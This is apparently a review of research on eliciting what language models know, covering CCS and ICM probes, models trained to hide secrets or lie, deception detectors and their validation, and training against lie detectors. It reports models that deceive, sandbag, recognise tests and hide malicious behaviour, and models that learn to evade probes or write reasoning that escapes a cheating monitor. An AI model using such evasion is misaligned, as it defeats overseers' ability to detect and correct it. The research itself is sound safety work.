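The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second measures confidence and is small when at least one probability is close to zero.

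| *p*(*x*⁺) | *p*(*x*⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Without the confidence term, a probe could reach a loss of zero by giving every text a probability of 0.5. The third pair has the highest loss because the probe rates both "yes" and "no" as probably true.

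The last row reverses the first and has the same loss, so training could just as easily produce a probe that gives high scores to falsehoods. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways round and reported the higher accuracy, which uses a small amount of information from the labels. They also describe a way to choose between the two readings without labels, using statements joined by "and".

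Normalisation is necessary because the two texts in each pair also differ in their last word. A probe that detected only whether a text ended in "Yes" would give every pair the probabilities 1 and 0, so its loss would be zero even though it answered yes to every question.

Across ten sets of questions and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for their tendency to favour one answer, and probes trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. CCS closed about 24% of the gap between direct questioning and labelled probes. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. This didn't mislead most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. This result, though from a single model, was the most promising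 for finding latent knowledge, because CCS could still find the right answer in the activations when the output was often wrong.

### Other features that satisfy the same test

The CCS loss doesn't measure whether answers are true. Suppose a probe responds only to whether a question has an even number of letters. It gives the pair (1, 0) when the number is even and (0, 1) when it is odd, so its loss is zero on every question. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a zero-loss probe like this exists for any yes-or-no feature of the questions. They didn't prove that training will find it. That depends partly on how prominent the feature is in the model's activations, and whether the number of letters is even probably isn't prominent.

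Farquhar and colleagues tested what the probes learn by adding irrelevant features to film reviews that the probes were meant to classify as positive or not. When they ended each review with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, accuracy fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes sorted the reviews perfectly by their last word.

In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced a character called Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. The researchers also chose her opinion of each review at random and included it in the prompt. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. Probes trained on correct labels still worked well, so the activations contained the right answer, but the search without labels found a more salient feature, Alice's opinion.

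Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text, so the Alice result doesn't prove that they had found a representation of her beliefs. Another experiment avoided this problem by leaving out Alice's opinion on the text in question. She sorted example texts by topic correctly, except that she always gave a wrong answer for companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes still gave the answer she would have given about companies, though two other methods that don't use labels mostly gave the right one. The evidence that a probe can pick up a character's implied view is therefore weaker than the evidence that a planted phrase can distract it.

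Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction along which data vary most. PCA does not require answers to be consistent, but its answers agreed with those of CCS more often than the two methods' accuracies alone would predict. An earlier analysis they cite found PCA about 97 to 98% as effective as CCS. The success of CCS seems to come mostly from comparing "Yes" and "No" versions of the same question, and little from requiring consistent probabilities.

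One attempted fix, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), groups pairs with similar activations and normalises each group separately. This should remove a feature that separates the groups, such as whether the text contains "Banana" or "Shed", but the most salient remaining feature may still not be truth.

Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this. A model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe. A communist and a libertarian can each hold largely consistent views, so researchers can't use a consistency test to tell which of them is right.

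Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* after testing CCS and a probe trained on labels. Both methods failed to generalise in very basic ways. *Truth is Universal* reports, for example, that probes trained on plain statements failed on statements containing "not". According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann also found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has found truth.

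Their objection is compatible with language models having beliefs, and in *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a post about the same work, they reject recent arguments that models cannot have any. The follow-up, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), sets out four criteria that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief, and warns that designing a probe around only one of them is especially problematic.

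### Labels that predict one another

CCS checks each statement only against its own negation, while internal coherence maximisation (ICM) searches for a whole set of labels that fit together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, working largely at Anthropic, developed ICM in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025).

ICM works on a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. It gives each possible set of labels a score:

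score = α × Σ log *P*(label | its example and all the other labelled examples) − contradictions

The sum measures mutual predictability, or how confidently the model could guess each label after seeing the others. The researchers started with the weight α at 50 and sometimes lowered it. Contradictions are pairs of labels that break a simple rule, such as that two different answers to the same arithmetic problem can't both be right.

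Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Of the 16 ways to label these claims true or false, four avoid contradictions. One of the four favours honesty and correct code, which fits what the model has learned about the word "harmless", so the model can easily predict each label from the others. The opposite labels are equally consistent but fit the word badly. ICM can therefore use the meaning of the question to tell true from false, which the CCS loss can't do.

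Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Choose a few examples, typically eight, and label them at random, then remove any contradictions.
2. Choose another example and give it the label that the model considers most likely in view of the existing labels. The example may already have a label, which lets the search correct earlier mistakes.
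3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent combination for the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, usually discard it, but occasionally keep it so that the search doesn't get stuck. This becomes rarer as the search goes on.
5. When the labels are complete, train the model on them.

The third step matters because the penalty for contradictions is small. The published formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so a contradiction lowers the score by two points. With α at 50, raising the model's confidence in a single label from 90% to 94% adds slightly more than that. Wen and colleagues found that many contradictions remained without the third step.

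The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models after training on different labels. CCS trains only a probe, and its figures are for the best layer and the better of the two directions.

| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (is this solution right?) | 78.1% | – | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA (is this a true answer or a misconception?) | 92.0% | – | 90.9% | 63.0% |
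| Alpaca (which reply is more helpful and harmless?) | – | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Blog posts (which author is a man?) | 80.5% | – | 79.7% | – |

The answer key for Alpaca is the majority vote of four people, while each human training label came from one person. ICM was therefore better than single raters' labels at teaching the model to predict what most people would prefer, which isn't the same as finding a truth that people had missed.

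The blog task is closer to a question that is hard to check, since five hired annotators identified the male author only about 60% of the time. ICM did almost as well on it as training on correct labels. Wen and colleagues chose this task to study an ability the models already had, not to make them better at guessing people's gender.

They also used a faster version of ICM on Claude 4 Sonnet. It labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, which they used to train a reward model and then an assistant. A stronger Anthropic reward model rated this assistant about as highly on average as one trained with the company's human labels. The assistant trained without them did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. In direct tests of the reward models, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average. It scored 66% on two difficult tests, while most of the others scored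 close to chance. Good human labels can evidently still teach a strong model something that its own predictions don't reveal.

Wen and colleagues also showed a limit of their method. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model to judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model doesn't connect a poem's quality with the word "sun". According to them, ICM can elicit only concepts that are already salient to the pretrained model. An AI might likewise have all the information needed to spot an unusual drug interaction but not connect it to the patient's question.

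### Attempts to reproduce the results

One of Wen's co-authors repeated the findings with separate code on a different Claude model. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, a team that included one of the original paper's authors, had much more trouble in their 2026 paper, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. They ran the published code on Alpaca with settings that Wen's team confirmed. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. On the blog task, it reached about 65%, then drifted down to 60%. Stopping at the peak would again have required an answer key.

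Shrivastava and colleagues then tested much simpler methods. Showing the model a few examples with random labels recovered 53 to 93% of the performance gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. The random labels can't have taught the model which answers were right, so much of the gain must come from showing it the kind of task. A slightly better method, bootstrapping, feeds the model's own predictions back to it as examples for the next round. With contradictions removed between rounds, it recovered 83 to 100% of the gap.

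These results make ICM's scores less impressive, since methods that take little compute come almost as close to correct labels on the same tasks. When the training sets grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy with correct labels rose by roughly ten points. The methods without labels gained less or nothing, and some fell to between 50 and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM itself at that size.

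Another problem with the TruthfulQA result is that it depended partly on the true labels. The published method counted answers to the same question as consistent if their predicted labels matched whenever their true labels did. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and its wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. A model that knows London is a capital can reject that answer, and the rule then makes it reject the others too. When Wen and colleagues removed this rule, the results got only moderately worse, so it doesn't explain most of the 90.9%.

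### When a false view is more coherent

In the poem test, the intended concept wasn't salient, and ICM did no better than guessing. If a different concept is salient, the failure could be worse, because the labels can be confident and consistent but wrong.

Suppose ICM labels 100 combinations of medicines and herbal remedies, 20 of which are dangerous. One set of labels marks every combination as safe, on the mistaken assumption that herbs are harmless. Each of these labels is easy to predict from the other 99, so suppose the model gives each one a probability of 98%. The correct labels follow a more complicated pattern, and even a model that knows a lot of pharmacology might give each of them only 95%. Neither set contains a contradiction. The log probabilities sum to about −2.0 for the false set and −5.1 for the correct one, so ICM would give the false set the higher score. These probabilities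 are invented, but they show that a false set of labels can be more coherent than the correct set if it follows a simpler pattern.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a general explanation of why methods such as ICM, bootstrapping and debate can improve a model. It treats them all as ways to find answers that are jointly likely according to the pretrained model, which are also the ones it can describe most briefly. This favours simple patterns and helps prevent the model from memorising errors in a small set of labels. But a pretrained model has learned what people write, so a misconception that many people repeat in the same way may also be short to describe.

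Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the problem directly in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using statements that PolitiFact had fact-checked. Each statement had one label for accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. With a prompt about which statements were accurate, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The exception, a method that combined many PCA probes, made the same kind of error on another dataset.

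Canavan and colleagues also added distracting features to school mathematics problems. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of grammatical tense usually by less than two. The loss seems to depend on how salient the feature is, although the researchers infer salience partly from the size of the loss.

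A further test mixed the mathematics problems with political questions that have no agreed right answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics, but none separated the two well. Canavan and colleagues report in their summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, that bootstrapping ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct, treating a coherent political outlook as fact.

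These tests used bootstrapping because ICM needed too much compute, and the largest model tested had 70 billion parameters. They are therefore only indirect evidence about ICM, and don't show how a current frontier model would behave. ICM's high score on TruthfulQA suggests that the truth can be more salient than a popular misconception. But people have already corrected those misconceptions in print, so the model was probably trained on the corrections. Its training text wouldn't contain corrections of a mistake that nobody has noticed.

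### What consistency can rule out

If a model gives a high probability to both "this combination is safe" and "this combination is dangerous", at least one estimate must be wrong, and we can tell this without an answer key. But many sets of answers contain no contradictions. Ten unrelated yes-or-no questions, each written as a statement and its negation, give 20 statements and 1,048,576 ways to label them true or false. Requiring opposite labels within each pair leaves 1,024 ways, only one of which is entirely correct.

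Checking for consistency rules out more combinations of answers when the questions are related. For instance, the answers "this painkiller raises blood pressure" and "this painkiller has no effect on blood pressure" can't both be true. But a false theory with enough supporting assumptions can also give consistent answers to every question, so telling it from the truth requires evidence from outside the set of answers.

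A small set of labelled easy questions is one source of such evidence. In another test, Canavan and colleagues examined whether their methods could pick out malicious computer commands after training on a set in which 99% or all of the commands were safe. With the 70-billion-parameter model, a probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers reached an AUROC of 0.87, while no method trained on the commands themselves exceeded 0.75. On a smaller model, the same kind of probe reached only 0.67. Combining easy labels with a consistency loss sometimes helped but didn't reliably overcome any of the problems they studied.

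The man with high blood pressure could still check the chatbot's answers for consistency by asking about the painkiller in several ways, and about its effects on the kidneys and on his other tablets. If the answers conflict, he has a good reason not to rely on them. But answers that agree may all rest on the same mistaken assumption, and asking again won't reveal it.

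## Finding knowledge that a model withholds

A chatbot's answers can also be consistent because they all leave out the same fact. If the chatbot never tells the man with high blood pressure that the painkiller is risky, it may lack that information, or it may have learned not to mention it.

A model can withhold knowledge in several ways. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, counts a false statement as a lie if the model believes it is false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, in which the model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. A model that simply refuses to discuss a subject withholds what it knows without doing either.

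To test a method for finding withheld knowledge, researchers need a model that uses a particular piece of knowledge but denies having it. They also need to know what that knowledge is, so they usually train such a model on purpose.

### Models with a planted secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built three families of these models from open models.

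| Secret | How the model uses it | What the model conceals |
|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | Gives hints in a guessing game | Never says the word |
| An encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish | Follows the instruction | Never reveals what it decoded |
| The user's gender | Fits its advice to a man or a woman | Denies knowing the gender |

The secret word and the user's gender never appeared in the training text, so the model had to infer them from the examples. Cywiński and colleagues checked that each model could use its secret in new tasks. These models did about as well as the original models did when the prompt stated the secret.

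A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret from a conversation and the output of one elicitation method. Black-box methods use only the audited model's input and output text, while white-box methods use its activations. One white-box method, the logit lens, converts the activations at a middle layer into the words the model would produce if processing stopped there. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into features that people can try to label.

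In ordinary conversations, where the replies contain clues, white-box methods improved the auditor's guesses in most tests. Readings from the original models, which had no secret, did not improve them, except with the encoded instructions, some of which the original model could already decode.

When the auditor had only the model's replies to direct questions about the secret, most were refusals, which contain no clue. Text-only methods did best here, and the leading ones succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and on gender, which guessing would get right half the time. White-box methods helped less, and no method worked well on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a question without using its secret, so the activations may not contain it at that moment, which would also limit a probe.

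An earlier draft of the paper reported much better white-box results on the secret word. That model's training data contained no unrelated conversations, so its activations leaned towards the secret whatever it was processing. Cywiński and colleagues then added ten times as many unrelated examples, and most of the apparent success disappeared. A planted secret can therefore be unrealistically easy to find, and a good score may show only that the training left an obvious trace.

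### Models trained to censor political topics

Some released models already withhold facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses open models that Chinese developers trained to avoid or misstate subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer questions about these subjects correctly, which suggests that they have the facts.

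The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 topics, kept the 100 that one of the models answered least accurately, and used 90 of those for the final test. They compiled an answer key of more than 1,500 facts from the replies of GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored OpenAI model, and had a Google model check them. This method is reasonable for well-documented events, but it limits the test to facts that other models can supply.

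For honesty training, the researchers fine-tuned the censored models on honest replies about unrelated subjects, including replies that admitted an earlier deception. They asked each question ten times and counted a fact as recovered if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it. In the smaller of the two main models, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the share of facts recovered rose from 26% to 73%. The training data didn't mention the censored topics, so the model must already have had the facts.

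It is less clear that the training worked by making the model honest. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also made its answers more truthful, though by less, and Casademunt and colleagues suggest that any further training may partly undo the censorship. Some text-only methods also worked well, and the best of them also worked on three much larger censored models. But one that had been highly effective on planted secrets made the Qwen3 models less honest, and no method removed all the false answers.

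The researchers also tested ways to detect false answers. The simplest was to show a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and ask whether it was accurate. This worked nearly as well as having GPT-4.1 mini judge the answers. Asking a model to admit inaccuracies was less reliable, and the smaller model admitted them more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

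Their probes were trained on 306 pairs of examples. In each pair, the model made the same statement, once after being told to be accurate and once after being told to be inaccurate. On the smaller model, the probes did nearly as well as asking the model to judge its own answers and used much less compute, but on the larger model they did worse.

Casademunt and colleagues conclude that lie detection "may be a surprisingly easy problem". Their results support this for these models, but the test was fairly easy. They left out partly correct answers, and the censorship training had evidently not taught the models to defend a false answer when asked to judge it as if someone else had written it. A model trying to keep a secret would have a reason to lie when judging the answer too.

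### Probes for deliberate deception

A probe could help with such a model because it doesn't rely on the model's statements about itself. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to detect strategic deception. As Cooney and colleagues describe it, the probe learns from activations recorded under prompts that encourage honesty and prompts that encourage deception. It then averages its scores across the tokens of each new reply and flags the reply if the average is above a threshold that about 1% of ordinary, harmless replies exceed.

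Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole replies. With the threshold set as the paper described, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive replies in a role-playing test.

Even at the higher detection rate, many alarms would be false if lies are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are lies. A detector that catches 96% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers would flag 96 lies and 999 honest answers, so about 9% of its alarms would be real. If it caught 73.2% of lies instead, about 7% of its alarms would be real.

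Cooney and colleagues then tested whether detectors work on models that had learned through training to lie, which is closer to the case that worries safety researchers. They trained 13 models of seven types. Some believed that the user was a woman and denied it, and others deliberately got mathematics questions wrong when the questions were in English. For comparison, they told ordinary models to lie about trivia. The table gives median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The table also gives AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a lie.

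| Detector | Balanced accuracy: told to lie | Balanced accuracy: trained to lie | AUROC: told to lie | AUROC: trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe in the style of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier based on replies to unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

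The failure is partly due to the threshold. An AUROC of 0.75 means a probe still tends to score lies above honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary chat no longer falls between them. Finding a better threshold would require known lies from the model being investigated.

Training is also only part of the explanation. When Cooney and colleagues put the gender secret in an ordinary model's prompt, without special training, the "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, while the other two detectors were at or near chance. Those two apparently can't detect this kind of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. Only the "did you lie?" probe seems to have lost accuracy because of the training.

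The best detector was another AI model that read the reasoning the models wrote before answering. It scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie. But Cooney and colleagues kept only examples in which the written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, which favoured a detector that could read that reasoning.

### Why deception detectors are hard to validate

Measuring a detector's accuracy requires examples that are definitely deceptive and others that are definitely honest. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't yet have enough of them, because labelling an example requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

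A model that says something false may be responding by reflex rather than trying to deceive. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door when it wants to play outside. Its owner believes it needs the toilet, but the dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may likewise have learned a response to a name, without trying to make Alice believe anything. To tell the difference, researchers would have to change what the listener knows and see whether the model changes its behaviour. The same doubt applies to the "quirky" models that learned to make mistakes when a prompt contained the name Bob.

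A model may also be playing a role. In one widely used test, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance but added stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who had probably written such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications. A probe trained on examples like this might learn to detect fiction rather than deception.

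A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, it kept to that identity even under questioning, whereas telling it to stop role-playing almost always ended performances like the secret service one. They therefore think Gemini probably came to believe it was Qwen. If so, a probe that detected no lie would be right, though a researcher might count that as a miss.

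Cooney and colleagues found similar problems in earlier test models. The model that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to treat the user as a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time in new situations. Cooney and colleagues also tested their own gender models on tasks such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. Models built on one base model used the trained belief in 60% of cases, and those built on a newer one used it in 78%. The tasks didn't always require the belief, so even a model that held it firmly would score below 100%.

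Self-reports from Llama-3.3-70B, the base for many earlier test models, are also unreliable. When asked about hidden habits that nobody had trained into it, the model admitted to them on 17.5% to 20% of questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. In another set of examples built to test lie detectors, an automated check disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest answers.

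Testing lie detectors is also circular in a way that better labelling can't fix. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must first establish what it really believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. Every test set therefore contains only lies that somebody could already detect in some other way, and omits the most worrying lies, which nobody can detect.

Researchers most often get round this by using the model's written reasoning to label its answers, because a model that writes down its plan to deceive leaves little doubt. Smith and colleagues accept these labels for current models but not as a lasting solution. Any deception that the model didn't write down would be labelled honest, so a detector that only recognised incriminating phrases could get a perfect score. Future models may be able to plan a deception without writing anything, write in a code, or reason in a form that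 isn't language. The most sophisticated deception seen so far involved written reasoning, but Smith and colleagues point out that researchers might not have noticed deception without it.

How much this matters depends on how the detector is used. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for detectors. The weak hope is that they will be one useful tool among several in an investigation. The strong hope is that they will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a probability of at least 95% that it doesn't believe it has a particular goal. A probe that detects role-play or general misbehaviour may still satisfy the weak hope by pointing investigators to the right conversations. Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope far out of reach for current methods, but someone who has to rely on a single answer about a medicine needs something much closer to it.

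### Words a model is ready to say

A detector gives only a score. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper that Anthropic published in July 2026, describes a method that produces words. It is called the Jacobian lens, and it refines the logit lens. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer ℓ, position *t*), for *t*′ at or after *t*

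*J*ℓ measures how much a small change in the activations *h* at layer ℓ would change the final layer's activations, both at the current word and at later ones. It is averaged over 1,000 varied prompts, so it reflects what an activation generally disposes the model to say rather than its effect in one context. Multiplying new activations by *J*ℓ and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the model is most disposed to say, now or later.

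Some of these words appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done". In safety tests it sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests the model had recognised it was being tested. When the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had otherwise concealed, so they were affecting what it did. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

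The researchers call these representations a workspace, by analogy with a theory of human consciousness. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares them to thoughts that people can describe and use deliberately, unlike the brain activity that controls breathing. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

A word such as "trick" gives an investigator good reason to look further, but the lens doesn't show whether a claim is true, or even whether the model represents it as true. If the lens shows "dangerous" while the chatbot tells the man that his painkiller is safe, it may be because the model represents the combination as dangerous, but the model may also be processing the question or about to write "not dangerous". And if the model has learned a common misconception about the drug, the lens could show that just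 as clearly, which is the same worry as with a reporter that says what people would believe.

An empty reading from the lens is also weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. The researchers call the lens approximate and incomplete. It covers only concepts that match a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. When the researchers suppress the whole workspace, the model can still write fluently and draw many automatic inferences, so much of what it knows is beyond what the lens can show.

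Developers can also change what the lens shows. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. After this training, the lens showed words such as "honest" even during uninterrupted tasks, and the model behaved better. This is a promising way to influence a model, but it also means training can alter the evidence an investigator would use.

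### Training a model against a lie detector

If a detector can find lies, developers will be tempted to use it in training. The model might then stop lying or learn to tell lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, produced both outcomes with small Llama models.

They generated about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply to the same question. In one, a finance chief asks an entertainment app's AI whether anything unusual has happened, and the prompt records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. One reply admits this and the other denies it. The training then had four steps:

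1. Train a probe on 5% of the examples, using correct labels. This stands for careful and expensive human review.
2. Run the probe on the other examples. Give a truthful reply 1 point, a lie that the probe catches −1, and a lie that it misses 2. The last figure represents a hurried rater who prefers a pleasing falsehood.
3. Use these points to choose the preferred reply in each pair. An undetected lie beats the truth about 73% of the time.
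4. Train the model on the preferences, then measure how often it lies.

The best strategy under these rules is to lie without being caught. Cundy and Gleave compared two training algorithms. With GRPO, the model writes its own replies and a separate reward model scores them, so the model being trained can discover which replies score well. With DPO, it learns only from existing pairs of replies.

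| Algorithm | Lies the probe caught during labelling | Replies that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying rose abruptly once the probe caught fewer than about three quarters of the lies. The trained model then lied more than 85% of the time and nearly always evaded the probe. With a better probe, the data probably contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn to reward them. DPO models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates, apparently because they couldn't try out different lies during training and learn which ones the probe would miss.

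A penalty for changing too much also mattered. GRPO maximises

reward − β × (distance from the original model)

where the distance measures how far the model's choice of words has shifted. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a large β brought lying close to zero. With β below 0.05, about 90% of replies were undetected lies, and at very low values they all followed the same odd template. Cundy and Gleave recommend a probe that catches more than 90% of lies, an algorithm like DPO, a strong penalty, and a separate detector that developers keep out of training to check for evasion.

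They also cite earlier work with both outcomes. Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by using a probe to help choose among a model's replies. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat, and the model learned to write reasoning that did not set off the monitor. Such training can therefore remove the evidence that researchers currently trust most.

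The favourable results depend on conditions that would be difficult to meet for claims that are hard to check. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, a lie was a reply that contradicted the prompt, so they could label examples correctly and measure how many lies the probe caught. They also trained the probe on the same kind of examples it later judged. Cooney and colleagues' results suggest how much worse a probe might do elsewhere. Their "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 on trained liars, so if it wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers, it would catch only 31% of lies. When Cundy and Gleave used GRPO to train a model with a probe that caught 57% of lies, the model ended up lying almost all the time.

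## Whether results on checkable questions carry over to uncheckable ones

Every accuracy figure for debate, weak-to-strong training or truth probes comes from questions whose answers somebody knew. Anyone who relies on these methods for a hard-to-check claim has to assume they work about as well there. The risk of that assumption depends on why the claim is hard to check.

### Three kinds of hard-to-check claim

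Some claims that can't be checked now can be checked later. If a chatbot tells a man with high blood pressure that a painkiller won't raise his readings over the next month, he can find out by taking it and measuring them, but too late to help him decide whether to take it.

Other claims could be checked now, but only with great effort or expense. To learn whether the combination raises the risk of stroke by a tenth in men of his age, researchers would need a trial with thousands of patients. Long proofs and analyses of large datasets also take great effort to check.

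A third kind of question has no agreed test. Whether relief from pain is worth a slightly higher risk of stroke depends on what the patient values, and two doctors with the same data may disagree. Much of strategy, ethics and philosophy is like this.

Advice such as "You should take it" often combines a forecast, a statistical estimate and a judgement about what matters. A method that handles the first two can still leave the advice unsupported.

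### What each method has to assume

Debate needs an argument that breaks down into steps a judge can decide, and the breakdown has to be stable, so that small doubts about the steps don't overturn the conclusion. Weak-to-strong training needs supervisors whose errors aren't systematic. A probe needs the direction it learned on checkable statements to mean the same thing on uncheckable ones. The table applies these requirements to each kind of claim and gives the closest evidence.

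| Claim | Method | What must hold | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time will settle it | Debate | The forecast follows from present facts and past frequencies that a judge can decide | None on forecasts |
| | Weak-to-strong training | Supervisors' forecasts don't all err in the same direction | None on forecasts |
| | Probe | The model represents "will happen" the way it represents "is true" | None on forecasts |
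| Costly to settle | Debate | The judge can decide each step, and the debaters can find any serious flaw | Some: critics helped in three of five pairings on code and puzzles |
| | Weak-to-strong training | Supervisors guess where they lack knowledge and don't share a misconception | Mixed: large gains on familiar questions, about 2% of the gap on unfamiliar images |
| | Probe | The model has already worked out the answer, and the direction still marks it | Mostly unfavourable: AUROC of 0.57 when a probe trained on two-city counts met five-city counts |
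| No agreed test | Debate | Judges' verdicts on the steps are good enough to define the right answer | None: nobody can score accuracy |
| | Weak-to-strong training | Raters differ because of noise, not because of their values | Weak: about 10% of the gap on preferences between chatbot replies |
| | Probe | Factual truth and sound value judgements share a direction | Some on labelled ethical statements, none on disputed ones |

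None of the main experiments, from the hidden-story debates to the probes on statements about cities, included questions about the future. This is a strange omission, because forecasts are the only hard-to-check claims that can eventually be checked just by waiting.

The middle rows have the most evidence, but the experiments used short tasks in place of long ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* presents transfer to subjects without an automatic check only as a hypothesis. More experiments could fill the gaps in the first six rows. In the last three rows, experiments could show whether judges agree with one another or stand by their verdicts after reflection, but neither result would show that the verdicts are right.

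Developers can get some warning by sorting checkable questions by how long an expert needs to check them, from a minute to a week, and seeing whether a method's accuracy falls as checking time increases. If accuracy holds steady, that would support trusting the method on questions that take somewhat longer to check. It wouldn't support trusting the method on a different kind of question, such as one that nobody has answered, if the tested questions all had answers in the training text.

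### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Among questions whose answers take a lot of work to check, mathematical ones should be the easiest, because mathematicians largely agree on what a proof is and a computer can sometimes check one. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, and most results each took about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro.

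Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the manuscripts' main results have a version in Lean, a programming language in which a small program checks every step of a proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

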